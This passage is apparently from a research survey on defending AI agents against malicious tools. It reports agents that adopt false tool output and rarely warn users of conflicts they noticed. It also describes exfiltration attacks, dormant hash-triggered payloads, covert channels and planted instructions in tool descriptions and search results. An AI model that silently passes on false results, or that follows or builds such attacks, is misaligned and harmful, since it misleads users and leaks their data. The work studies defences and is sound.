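- The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contained the false content, out of the runs in which a tool had delivered it.
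- The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the same model had answered correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts.

They tested 14 models with three tools. The first was web search, and they rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The second was another language model that summarised documents, and they changed one main claim in each summary. The third ran the agent's code, and they altered the numbers it returned. The table shows average percentages for plausible errors.

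| Tool | Test material | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summarising model | 45 documents | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 300 arithmetic problems | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Some adoption of false web search results is reasonable, because a model should rely on a search over its memory when facts change quickly. The override rate is harder to justify. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named a different animal after reading the altered results. Agents repeated nonsensical errors less often, but they still did so in 12.6 per cent of runs when the search results gave "11" or a similarly unrelated value as the answer.

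This design is closer to a compromised tool than Kraishan's single fault is, because the error persisted. In the arithmetic test, the tool multiplied the result by the same wrong factor each time the code ran, so the agent could not get the correct result by calling the tool again.

Yang and colleagues also tested four more capable models on 90 of the search questions. Adoption rates were 52 per cent for GPT-5.4, 59 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, and 49 per cent for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Override rates were between 33 and 40 per cent. Each model answered each question only once with the altered results, and the estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 14 to 55 per cent. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the four models, but they show that the problem was not confined to small or old models.

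Reasoning had different effects in the two studies. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. Yang and colleagues found that switching on reasoning in two sizes of Qwen3 made the models adopt plausible errors less often with all three tools. The difference may be due to how the studies measured errors, because Kraishan counted only problems that the agent mentioned in its messages. A model that noticed an error but didn't mention it scored as if it had missed it.

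Models often notice a conflict without telling the user. Two Qwen3 reasoning models noted a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of the arithmetic runs in which they gave the false number, though these figures are somewhat inflated because remarks about rounding or formatting also counted as conflicts. Their reasoning contained the correct number in 73 and 64 per cent of those runs. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2 per cent of final answers with false content included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

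The source of a number also seems to affect how likely a model is to use it. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2 per cent of false numbers when a code tool returned them, but 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output. Yang and colleagues caution that the two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to a tool.

### Telling the model to be careful

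The easiest remedy to try is asking the agent to check its tools' results. Kraishan added one line to the prompt telling two models to consider after every call whether the result was what they expected. This did not improve the rate at which they noticed wrong values, which went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

Yang and colleagues had a little more success with an instruction to verify conflicting results through further tool calls. Across six models, it reduced adoption of false results from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent in arithmetic and from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent in web search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge lowered adoption in web search more, to 67.6 per cent. But it also reduced accuracy when the search results were correct, from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent, because the models rejected some of them.

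Training helped less. The most effective of the methods tested on three models rewarded the model for preferring answers that did not adopt the false result, and it reduced how often models adopted that result in search by at most 4.7 percentage points.

They also attached reliability labels to the altered search results and told the models to take the labels into account. With the label "low", the six models still adopted 70.3 per cent of the false answers, compared with 74.9 per cent with "high" and 75.4 per cent with no label or instruction. A label that the model only reads is therefore a much weaker defence than one that a policy layer enforces.

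## Experiments with runtime defences against malicious tools

Software outside the model can limit what a malicious tool does even if the model fails to detect it. Aun and colleagues compared several such defences against tools that carry a valid signature and do their advertised job while hidden code steals data. They wrote five MCP servers (for documents, databases, web access, code checking and mail) and signed 52 updates that contained hidden code. The test machine held one fictional user's files, including personnel, board and finance documents.

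Each protected item contained a fresh random string, called a canary. A monitoring program counted a leak when a canary reached a recipient without clearance for it, even if the tool had disguised the string as hexadecimal text or zero-width characters. The updates produced 51 attack cases, and each defence was tested on every case three times, for 153 runs per defence.

| Set-up | What it controls | Runs with a leak | Share |
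|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Who published the code | 114 | 74.5% |
| Labels added | Where the agent may send each reply | 108 | 70.6% |
| Confinement added | Which files and hosts the tool can reach | 51 | 33.3% |
| Fresh process for each call added | What the tool remembers between calls | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution, one copy per call | What the tool remembers, using a faster method | 9 | 5.9% |
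| Germline execution, full version | Which data can reach each destination | 0 | 0% |

All six set-ups completed every step of a harmless workload, so none of them reduced leaks by breaking the tools.

### Why labels changed so little

Adding labels reduced the number of runs with leaks by only six. In those six, the agent had forwarded protected replies to someone without clearance, which the labels prevented, and the hidden code had leaked nothing. The tools themselves leaked data in 108 runs both with and without labels.

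Most of the hidden code sent data out from inside the tool during the call, so a label on the reply couldn't stop it. Tools that hid data from an earlier call in a later reply leaked in 12 of 30 runs, with or without labels. Labels should have worked better against these tools, because the agent has to pass the reply on, but they came from the inputs of the current call and didn't cover what the tool had stored earlier.

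CaMeL's reference interpreter made the same mistake in the test described earlier. Aun and colleagues ran that test on handwritten plans, without a language model, and the interpreter let the repeated private email through in both normal and strict modes. They could not obtain any code for FIDES, so the comparison shows how labels of this kind behave but does not test Microsoft's system.

### Confinement with AgentBound

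Confinement cut the number of leaks by more than half. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to confine MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. At start-up, the user turns each entry into a specific permission, such as access to one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment that holds only the permitted folders and settings, and a firewall blocks all hosts the user has not permitted.

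Bühler and colleagues first tested container restrictions on a server of their own that stole SSH keys. Without a container, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With the file system restricted as well, it could not read the key.

A further test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight and missed five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only those that needed forbidden access. One of the eight was a Google Maps server whose code assembled an attacker's network address from character codes. The firewall allowed only Google's address, so the connection failed. One of the five it missed was a clock server whose description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. A separate wallet tool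 made the transfers, and it had permission to do so.

The Google Maps result depends on where the manifest came from. Bühler and colleagues generated it from the harmless original, so it listed only Google's host. A malicious publisher would write the manifest for its own server and could list the attacker's host too. The user would then have to notice the strange address when approving the manifest. AgentBound also downloads and installs the package before it closes the network, so malicious code that runs during installation would still have a connection.

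Writing manifests for existing servers takes work, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them for 296 popular ones. They report that developers found 80.9 per cent of the drafts correct, which is 17 of only 21 verdicts. Of the 96 developers they contacted, 71 never replied and four were still discussing the draft. In a separate comparison with 48 manifests written by hand, 23 of the 29 differences were permissions that the draft had left out. Such an omission may stop a tool from working, but it doesn't give an attacker more access.

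The container added at most about 0.4 seconds to server startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. For a local tool, this small delay is worth accepting to stop every attack that needs a forbidden file or host.

### MCPGuard-Dynamic and the permitted destination

Meta released a stricter system, MCPGuard-Dynamic, in May 2026. It uses eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the Linux kernel, to control which files, programs and hosts a tool can use, and it can apply its policy afresh for each call. Aun and colleagues tested it in a six-call session in which the agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to an outside text-recognition service and posted a summary of a press release on a public blog.

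One malicious tool opened a connection to a host that was not on the list. All four configurations with the kernel checks blocked it in every trial, and the three without them let it through. A second tool kept the personnel and board documents in memory and added them to the next request to the text-recognition service. A third added files that the policy allowed it to read but that the call did not need. Both of these attacks succeeded in every trial under all seven configurations.

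The text-recognition service was on the allowlist because the tool needed it, and MCPGuard-Dynamic doesn't check which items a permitted request contains. Aun and colleagues describe the result as a limit of the design rather than a flaw in the code. Reapplying the policy for each call didn't help, because the process kept its memory between calls.

Germline execution stopped the attack with stored documents in all three trials of the same session. This is the only attack with a matched comparison between the two systems. The version of the third tool written for germline execution sent nothing in this session even without a defence, so testing it could not reveal a difference.

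### What a fresh process leaves open

Ending the tool's process after every call removes anything the tool has kept in memory. The table shows how many runs leaked for six kinds of attack in the main comparison.

| Attack | Runs | With labels | With confinement | With fresh processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send data straight to an unlisted host | 15 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie dormant before leaking | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
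| Carry data over from earlier calls | 15 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Add permitted files the call does not need | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Hide earlier data in a reply | 30 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Pass data through a second server | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the remaining leaks came from calls that held several items, because hidden code could still mix those items. The attack through a second server also still worked, because one tool left data that another tool collected.

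### One call through germline execution

Germline execution controls which data the tool's code can see. It is named after the germline, the cells that pass on inherited traits, which August Weismann argued are unaffected by anything the body acquires during life. When the deployer installs a tool, the system checks its signature and starts a germline process, which loads the code and never receives user data. For each call, this process makes disposable copies of itself. The copies have no network connection of their own, so every request goes through a trusted program called the broker.

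In the refund call described earlier, `lookup_account` receives an invoice and an employee's personnel record, but the outside bank directory has clearance only for the invoice. The agent may see both documents. The call runs as follows:

1. The broker groups the receivers by the documents they may see. It uses the labels, the clearances and the list of destinations in the tool's manifest, but never the contents of the documents. The directory forms one group with the invoice, and the agent forms another with both documents.
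2. Before making each copy, the broker checks the germline process for extra threads, open channels and shared memory that could carry data between copies. If it finds any, it refuses to run the tool.
3. The first copy receives the invoice and, in place of the personnel record, only its name with empty contents. The broker sends this copy's query to the directory, returns the reply and records both. It then discards the copy's result and ends the copy.
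4. The second copy receives both documents. The broker does not deliver its query to the directory but compares it with the first copy's. If the two match, the second copy gets the recorded reply. If the code has added the employee's salary, they differ, and the copy gets an empty placeholder.
5. The second copy returns an account number to the agent and ends. The label on the result covers both documents, everything the directory may see and any stored data the copy received.

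The malicious code runs in both copies, but the first copy has no salary to add to the query, and the second copy's query never leaves the machine. If a tool needs to keep data between calls, the broker stores it separately for each clearance level. Data held only in the tool's own memory is lost after each call.

The version with one copy per call tests whether the separation matters. Each copy starts fresh but holds every document in its call, and this version leaked in nine runs.

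The broker makes a copy for every destination in the manifest, even one that the tool might not contact, because waiting to see whether the tool contacts it would reveal information. If the copy with the personnel record could decide whether the directory gets a query, a malicious tool could send a harmless query for a 1 and none for a 0. Aun and colleagues built such a tool and recovered all 64 bits of a secret in 64 calls. When the broker made copies for every declared destination, the destination received no information about the secret.

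### The guarantee and its assumptions

Aun and colleagues prove that this design has a property called noninterference. Take two runs of the same call that differ only in the contents of documents that destination d may not see. In both runs, d receives the same requests in the same order. In the notation used earlier for invocation purity, the requests that the broker delivers satisfy

Delivered_k(d) = F(m, X_d, s_d, τ, R_d).

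A tool may violate invocation purity, but the theorem applies to what the broker delivers, so it holds for any code the publisher signs. The proof traces requests to d, which come only from the copy for d's group. That copy starts without user data and receives only public information, items that d may see and replies within d's clearance, so whatever its code computes can depend on nothing else.

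The theorem needs five assumptions:

- A copy can communicate only through the broker, leaving aside what someone could infer from timing.
- The germline process has never held user data.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the deployer's policy and the signature check are correct.
- The call's arguments, the names of the documents and their labels are public.
- A reply from a destination counts as data with that destination's whole clearance.

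The fourth assumption is the hardest for an ordinary agent to meet. Models often write private content into arguments, such as the text of an email or a search phrase. In the experiments, the arguments were only file paths and settings, and all secret content was in labelled documents. If an agent typed an employee's salary into an argument, every copy would receive it. A deployer would therefore have to change how the agent passes data for the guarantee to apply.

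The exclusion of timing is less serious in practice because the broker runs the copies one after another. When copies ran at the same time, one could signal to another at roughly 38 to 48 bits per second. Running them in sequence lowered the rate to at most 0.61 bits per second.

### Generated attacks and an agent that chooses its own calls

The 153 runs, which produced no leaks, mainly test the implementation, because the theorem already rules out leaks through a request if its assumptions hold. Aun and colleagues designed the defence and the attacks, so the figures for the other defences depend on which attacks the team chose.

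The experiments also used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write a wider range of hidden code for a note-reading tool. The model produced 92 distinct programs in 189 attempts, and 91 of them leaked a canary when no defence was active. A list of permitted hosts stopped the 71 that contacted an attacker's host but none of the 20 that used a permitted one. Germline execution stopped all 91.

The list's success rate of 78 per cent depends on the mix of attacks, and would have been lower if more of the programs had used permitted hosts. An attacker who knows about the list has good reason to choose a permitted host.

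The main comparison used a fixed sequence of calls. In a further test, Qwen3-32B chose every call in seven document tasks and completed all seven with each tool and each defence. The table shows how many canaries leaked.

| Hidden code | Signature | Labels | Confinement | Germline execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries data over from earlier calls | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lies dormant before leaking | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
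| Hides earlier data in a reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sends data straight out | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds permitted files | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The counts were the same in three repetitions. Labels again made no difference. A user judging the agent by its results would have seen seven finished tasks every time.

### Cost, and tools on someone else's server

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process. The advantage shrinks when a call needs several copies, because they run one after another. A summary that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds, compared with 103 for a fresh process. In the harmless workload, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy.

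Four official MCP servers also worked without changes to their code. Over 780 calls, they returned the same output as without protection, except for the current time in one tool's replies. Median call times rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. That is a large relative increase, but it hardly matters when a language model takes much longer to choose the next step. In the tests with Qwen3-32B, a typical task took 2.04 seconds with germline execution and 1.81 to 1.97 seconds with the other defences.

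None of this works for a tool on the publisher's servers, because the deployer can't copy its process. Aun and colleagues instead use worst-case labels, which also blocked legitimate public posts in the test described earlier. When a remote tool with memory repeated earlier data, two canaries reached a public destination under ordinary labels and none under worst-case labels. These labels control only where the agent sends the tool's replies. The publisher can still pass on data its server has already received, so the deployer still has to limit what the agent sends to the tool.

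### Harms the comparison left out

Aun and colleagues tested germline execution only against leaks. A compromised `lookup_account` could return the attacker's account number from its second copy, and germline execution would pass that number to the agent with a correct confidentiality label. It would also allow a harmful command to a permitted host.

The theorem doesn't cover the postmark-mcp leak either. It treats the mail service as the destination, and the service has to see the email. Adding a blind-copy address therefore doesn't send the service any document it isn't allowed to see. To stop this leak, the company needs the mail gateway described earlier.

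The comparison is therefore strong evidence that labelling output does little to prevent leaks, but it is almost no evidence about how well labels work against false results or misleading output. Labels should work best against misleading output, because that attack succeeds only if the agent itself proposes the harmful call.

### NeuroTaint and influence through the model

Testing labels against misleading output raises the question of which calls the output influenced. FIDES avoids this question by lowering the label of the whole conversation once the model has read untrusted text. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the influence from the agent's logs. Their program, NeuroTaint, runs after the agent has finished, so it can reveal an attack but not prevent it.

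For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint looks for traces of every untrusted source that came before it. It checks for a unique marker it added to the source, then for shared wording and finally for similar meaning. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text. It also stores these links with the agent's saved memory, so if the agent saves a note from an outside document and uses it in a report days later, NeuroTaint can still trace the report to the document.

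Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms among the other 200. A baseline modelled on FIDES found 108. It also raised 106 false alarms, because it treated almost any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive call as evidence of influence.

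The baseline's results probably understate how well FIDES works. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that it didn't recognise their tools, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. FIDES is also meant to block calls before they run, and blocking a call as a precaution serves that purpose even when a later audit would find no influence.

In 40 of the scenarios, the source changed what the agent did without its text appearing in the call. In one, a poisoned search result contained an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an attacker's server before running any code. NeuroTaint detected 37 of the 40, and the baseline detected 17. These scenarios test integrity more directly than the leak comparison does, but the hostile text came from web pages, emails and documents that uncompromised tools relayed. Uncompromised tools also relayed the hostile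 text in the AgentDojo tests, in which no genuine attack succeeded against FIDES when it enforced its policies.

A compromised tool could write the same text into its output. An enforced label works the same way in this case if it is based on the tool's identity, so the AgentDojo result should also apply to misleading output from a malicious tool body. It is less clear that NeuroTaint's result would, because its checks depend on similarity thresholds and an attacker who controls the output could word it to stay below them. Cai and colleagues also exclude text disguised with look-alike characters.

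When a better model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 93.5 to 54.7 per cent. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model refused some attacks before they reached a sensitive call. The benchmark counts these scenarios as misses even though no harm occurred, so the lower rate doesn't show that NeuroTaint became worse at detecting influence. When Opus 4.6 instead reviewed the original alerts, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 genuine cases.

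NeuroTaint can't distinguish a false result from a true one. In the invoice agent, it would trace the account number in `pay` back to `lookup_account` whether or not the number was correct, so every payment would produce the same alert. After a loss, though, the company could use that trace to identify the tool that had supplied the number.

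## Tests of whether code inspection finds malicious tools

A deployer who inspects a tool body hopes to find a problem before the agent's first call, instead of tracing it after a loss.

Static inspection means reading the code without running it. Simple scanners search for suspicious patterns, such as a command that starts another program. More thorough ones follow data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. Both need readable code, which the publisher of a remote tool may not provide.

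An inspector can also run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment with invented files and passwords, and record what it does. This can work without the source code, but it reveals only behaviour that the test inputs trigger. The inspector must also know what to look for. For example, *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious agent skills, confirms a code attack when the recorded network, file or process events match a list of expected domains, paths or commands.

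The third method uses a language model to check whether a tool's code matches its description. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), the model receives the tool's main function, its helper functions and any sensitive calls, then gives a score from 0 to 100, with a score above 50 indicating a mismatch. Two comparisons run separately, and a further prompt settles disagreements. Unlike a pattern search, a model can take the tool's purpose into account, but it also needs readable code, and an attacker can mislead it with comments in the code.

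Combining methods doesn't remove the errors. In a test of eight benign and eight malicious tools, *ToolGuardian*'s rule-based policy rejected six malicious tools and no benign ones when it used descriptions and recorded runs. With source analysis added, it rejected a seventh malicious tool but also two benign ones, including an administration tool that could run programs and capture the screen.

### The MalTool benchmark

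Hu and colleagues ran a much larger test. They used language models to write malicious Python functions with 13 behaviours:

- *Confidentiality*: sending the call's arguments to an attacker's server, saving them in a local file for later theft, sending out a local file, searching for stored credentials, and using a stolen key.
- *Integrity*: inserting false records into the agent's memory or knowledge base, deleting files, deleting database records, and downloading a program.
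- *Availability*: occupying the processor, occupying the graphics processor, delaying the reply by at least 60 seconds, and encrypting files.

None of the 13 is a false return value. The closest is inserting false records, but that test checked only whether the record appeared in a database. The benchmark therefore does not show whether a scanner would detect a `lookup_account` tool that returns the attacker's account number.

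MalTool, the program that generated the functions, ran each one and kept it only if it did the intended damage and differed enough in structure from earlier ones. This produced 100 functions per behaviour, or 1,300 standalone malicious tools. Commercial models with safety training could also write them, for an average of 1.3 to 3.3 cents each. An attacker can therefore afford thousands of variants, which makes comparing code with known malware less useful.

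Hu and colleagues also collected 10,573 real tools from three public platforms. They added one malicious function to each of 5,727 tools and kept the other 4,846, from 1,147 repositories, as benign examples. One altered tool sent an email's recipient, subject and text to the attacker before sending the email as usual. The researchers ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them still did their advertised job.

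The study tested six detectors. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for insecure or malicious patterns. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group were built for agent tools and use language models as part of their analysis. The last row of the table counts a tool as flagged if any detector flagged it. All figures are percentages. The miss rates are averages across the 13 behaviours, calculated from the published results.

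| Detector | Standalone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| Bandit | 41.2 | 13.5 | 62.8 |
| Semgrep | 98.8 | 56.7 | 17.3 |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59.1 | 63.1 | 37.7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 69.8 | 63.0 | 0.6 |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85.4 | 62.7 | 36.1 |
| Any of the six | 25.5 | 7.6 | 65.7 |

Bandit found most of the altered tools, but it also flagged most of the benign repositories. Cisco's scanner raised very few false alarms. It found 86 per cent of the altered tools that sent their arguments to an attacker's server, but none of those that inserted false database records or occupied the graphics processor. The result for argument leakage is encouraging, but the hidden code in those tools contacted the attacker's server directly. The line in postmark-mcp contacted no unusual host, so it would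 probably have been harder to spot.

The results for altered tools overstate how well the detectors work. Hu and colleagues point out that a scanner may flag an altered tool only because it would have flagged the benign original. If the six detectors together would have flagged 65.7 per cent of the originals anyway, they detected the added code in about 78 per cent of the rest. This estimate is rough, because the false-alarm rate is measured per repository and one repository can contain many tools, but it is close to the detectors' 74.5 per cent detection rate for standalone tools. Hu and colleagues suggest that malicious code may also stand out more when ordinary code surrounds it.

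The combined detectors' published accuracy of 81.4 per cent is also misleading. About 86 per cent of the test items were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher.

### Ten malicious tools in a thousand

Malicious tools are much rarer on a real platform than in this benchmark. Let p be the share of tools that are malicious, s the share of malicious tools that a scanner flags, and f the share of benign tools that it flags. The probability that a flagged tool is malicious is then

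P = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 10 of 1,000 tools are malicious. The combined detectors would catch about 92.4 per cent of the malicious tools and wrongly flag about 65.7 per cent of the others, if the false-alarm rate for repositories also applies to single tools. They would raise about 9 true alarms and 650 false ones. Only about 1.4 per cent of flagged tools would be malicious, so a reviewer would have to examine about 70 to find one. Hu and colleagues cite a study that found malicious tools to be rare in practice. If only one tool in 1,000 were malicious, the reviewer would have to examine about 700 flagged tools to find it.

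The absence of an alarm is more informative. About 340 of the 1,000 tools would pass all six detectors, and on average fewer than one of those would be malicious. A deployer who needs only one of several similar tools could choose from the tools that pass, though this would mean rejecting many good ones.

Cisco's scanner alone would flag about four malicious tools and six harmless ones. A small company could review those ten tools by hand, but the scanner would miss six other malicious tools. Attackers can also run public scanners on their own code before publishing it, so the detection rate, s, may be lower in practice.

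### Comparing declared and actual behaviour

Hu and colleagues recommend checking a tool's code against its description. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, do this with a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. For a skill s, let D(s) be the capabilities it declares and A(s) those that its code and instructions contain. The mismatches are

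U(s) = A(s) \ D(s) and O(s) = D(s) \ A(s).

U(s) contains the capabilities that the skill has but doesn't declare, and O(s) contains those it declares but never uses. Code analysers and a language model extract both sets. If `lookup_account` declared only network access but also read stored passwords, U(s) would include the password access.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found at least one mismatch in 80.0 per cent of them. The figure rises to 91.0 per cent when skills are counted differently and mismatches that fitted no category are included. A deployer who rejected every skill with a mismatch would lose most of the registry's skills. Wu and colleagues therefore classified the causes, attributing 81.1 per cent of the classified mismatches to oversight and 18.9 per cent to hostile intent. These classifications came from fixed rules and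 a language model, so they are estimates of what the developers intended.

A detector based on this evidence reached an F1 score of 0.949 on a separate set of 906 skills. F1 combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of alarms that are correct. The share of correct alarms would be lower in a registry where malicious skills are rare, as the formula above shows.

Comparing capabilities also misses harm done with a declared capability. Postmark-mcp declared that it sent email, and the line added to it also sent email. Similarly, a tool needs no extra capability to return a false account number. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their code analysis misses programs that choose at run time which function to call and undercounts flows across several JavaScript or TypeScript files.

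### Following data through a server

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a program that looks for dangerous paths through an MCP server's code. It traces a call's arguments to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and traces outside content and private data to the tool's output. In one known flaw, inputs to a server for the version-control program Git could reach a function that runs commands on the machine.

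The program first has to find where each tool begins, which is difficult because developers register tools in many ways. In a sample of 100 Python projects, only 54 used the most direct form of declaration.

MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known flaws. Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 server repositories, where it flagged 424 servers. Manual review confirmed 118 dangerous paths in 87 of those servers, about one in five. The number of false alarms is manageable for such a large collection, but nobody knows how many flaws it missed there.

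These results apply to bugs. Hou and colleagues assume that the servers' developers are not malicious, so the test does not show how well the method works against a developer who disguises a path.

### Running tools with planted secrets

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) runs tools in a controlled environment with canaries, the unique strings described earlier, in the files, settings and call arguments. If a canary appears in a tool's output, data has flowed to the model from the place where the canary was put. The scanner also recognises canaries that the tool has encoded in a few simple ways, but not those it has encrypted or compressed. It separately records attempts to contact outside hosts.

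Getting the tools to run was the main difficulty. Of 91 repositories selected for testing, 35 completed a basic run, 19 could not be built, 31 failed to start properly, and 6 failed or timed out during a call. In a deeper test of the 35, the scanner ran 33 and found planted strings in the output of 12. Some of these cases were harmless, such as an error message that repeated an invalid argument. Four of the 33 showed network activity although none of their tools declared a network capability.

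Tan and colleagues stress that a scan that finds nothing does not prove there is no leak. Their scanner avoids calls that look destructive and tries only a few arguments, so it may never reach the harmful code.

### Decoys chosen after reading the code

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reduces that problem by reading the code before choosing the test. If a skill appears to search for passwords, SkillSentry adds a decoy password to the test environment. It runs the same task four times, with and without the skill, and in each case with and without the decoy. It reports a violation only if the harmful action was completed, happened only with the skill, and was not needed for the advertised task.

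One skill in the test was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. A language-model reviewer called Skill Vetter accepted this description, but when SkillSentry placed decoy files in the folder, the skill deleted files there without asking.

On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry found 96.1 per cent of the harmful skills and flagged 4.2 per cent of the benign ones. At those rates, scanning 1,000 skills of which 10 were malicious would produce about 10 true alarms and 41 false ones. Skill Vetter, running on the OpenClaw agent, found slightly more of the harmful skills but flagged 49.5 per cent of the benign ones. On *MalSkillBench*, Skill Vetter found 98.7 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged only 3.9 per cent of the benign ones, and its F1 score was slightly higher than SkillSentry's. A scanner's false-alarm rate on one benchmark therefore does not reliably predict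 its rate on another collection.

SkillSentry had a clearer advantage on skills rewritten to evade scanners. It found 76 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the method of disguise, while Skill Vetter found at most 22 per cent.

When SkillSentry ran skills without first reading their code, it raised no false alarms but found only 2 to 8 per cent of the harmful ones. Static analysis alone found 78 to 84 per cent. Combining the two methods requires readable code and a working test environment, and took about two minutes per skill on SkillTrustBench. If SkillSentry can't trigger a suspected behaviour, it reports the result as "unresolved" instead of treating the skill as safe.

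These were agent skills, and the harm consisted of actions such as deleting files or sending data, not of false results.

### Limits that better scanners cannot remove

No scanner can classify every program correctly. An attacker could write a tool that runs another program and sends the tool's arguments to the attacker only after that program finishes. To decide whether this tool ever leaks its arguments, a scanner would have to decide whether the other program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Every scanner must therefore miss some malicious programs, flag some harmless ones or leave some cases undecided.

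A deployer can avoid the problem by accepting only code in a restricted form that a checker can verify, as TACIT does for the Scala programs that agents write. However, the checker also rejects some harmless programs.

Dormant code is a more practical difficulty. A sandbox test with small invoices misses code that waits for a large one, but someone reading the code can see the condition. The attacker can hide the condition by storing only a hash of the triggering invoice, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the invoice if it is hard to guess. The tool hashes each invoice it receives and runs the hidden code when the hashes match. A reader can see the comparison but not which invoice will trigger the code. If the attacker also encrypts the hidden code with a key derived from that invoice, the reader can't see what the code does either.

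Neither MalTool nor the earlier test of two scanners on 120 malicious servers measured how well scanners find malicious code that waits for a particular input. In MalTool, Hu and colleagues placed the malicious code where it would run on every call, so their miss rates apply only to code that doesn't wait.

Even complete and readable source code may not match the program that runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example used a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the machine can run:

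1. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program.
2. He also made it recognise the source code of the compiler itself and add both alterations to the new compiler.
3. He then removed the alterations from the compiler's source code. The altered compiler put them back each time someone used it to build a new one.

Someone could read the source code of both the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. The same applies to a tool written in Python or JavaScript, because it depends on an interpreter and often on compiled libraries. An inspector always has to trust some layer that nobody has checked.

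### Version pinning and reproducible builds

An inspection covers only the version that someone inspected. Even a perfect review of postmark-mcp before version 1.0.16 would have found no backdoor.

Version pinning keeps the inspected version in use. The deployer records the exact version and a cryptographic hash of the package, and the installer refuses any package with a different hash. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the line added in 1.0.16. The deployer must also pin the libraries the tool uses, because an update to one of them can change what the tool does.

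Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone reviews and approves them. Unless the deployer confines the process, a pinned tool can still download new code while it runs, which is one of MalTool's 13 behaviours. Pinning a remote tool's description or version number does not stop the publisher from changing its code.

A developer may publish clean source code on GitHub but upload a different package to npm. Reproducible builds make such a mismatch detectable. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source and build tools gets the same package, byte for byte. Independent people can then rebuild the package and compare its hash with that of the published one. If the hashes match, a review of the source also applies to the package that users install. For postmark-mcp, comparing the package with the code in Postmark's own repository would have revealed the added line.

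A matching build does not show that the source is harmless, and it does not solve Thompson's problem if everyone uses the same altered compiler. To check the compiler, one can build its source with a second, independent compiler, use the result to build the source again, and compare this second build with the original compiler. This works if the builds are reproducible and the independent compiler does not contain the same alteration.

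## Why examining the code falls to the deployer

Pinning and reproducible builds tie a review to the package that runs, but they don't determine who should review it. The usual answer is the deployer. The reasoning is that a policy layer can't evaluate a tool's code because it receives only names, arguments and outputs, applies one set of rules to many tools, and often can't access the code. The deployer, by contrast, chooses the tool, holds the credentials, sets the labels and can refuse the tool. Some of these premises are stronger than others, and other parties could do some of the reviewing.

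### What the designers of policy layers assume

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, describe a policy layer for scripts, bots and agents. The layer receives each call as a tool name, arguments, context, a budget and metadata, then allows the call, denies it, asks for approval or changes it, for example by removing a secret. Sigdel and Baral assume that a tool's implementation is not malicious. Their design depends on this because the layer's policies and risk scores rely on each tool's declaration of whether it reads, writes, deletes, uses the network or runs commands. If the publisher of `lookup_account` declared it read-only but its code sent invoices to a stranger, the layer would score the risk of every call to it too low.

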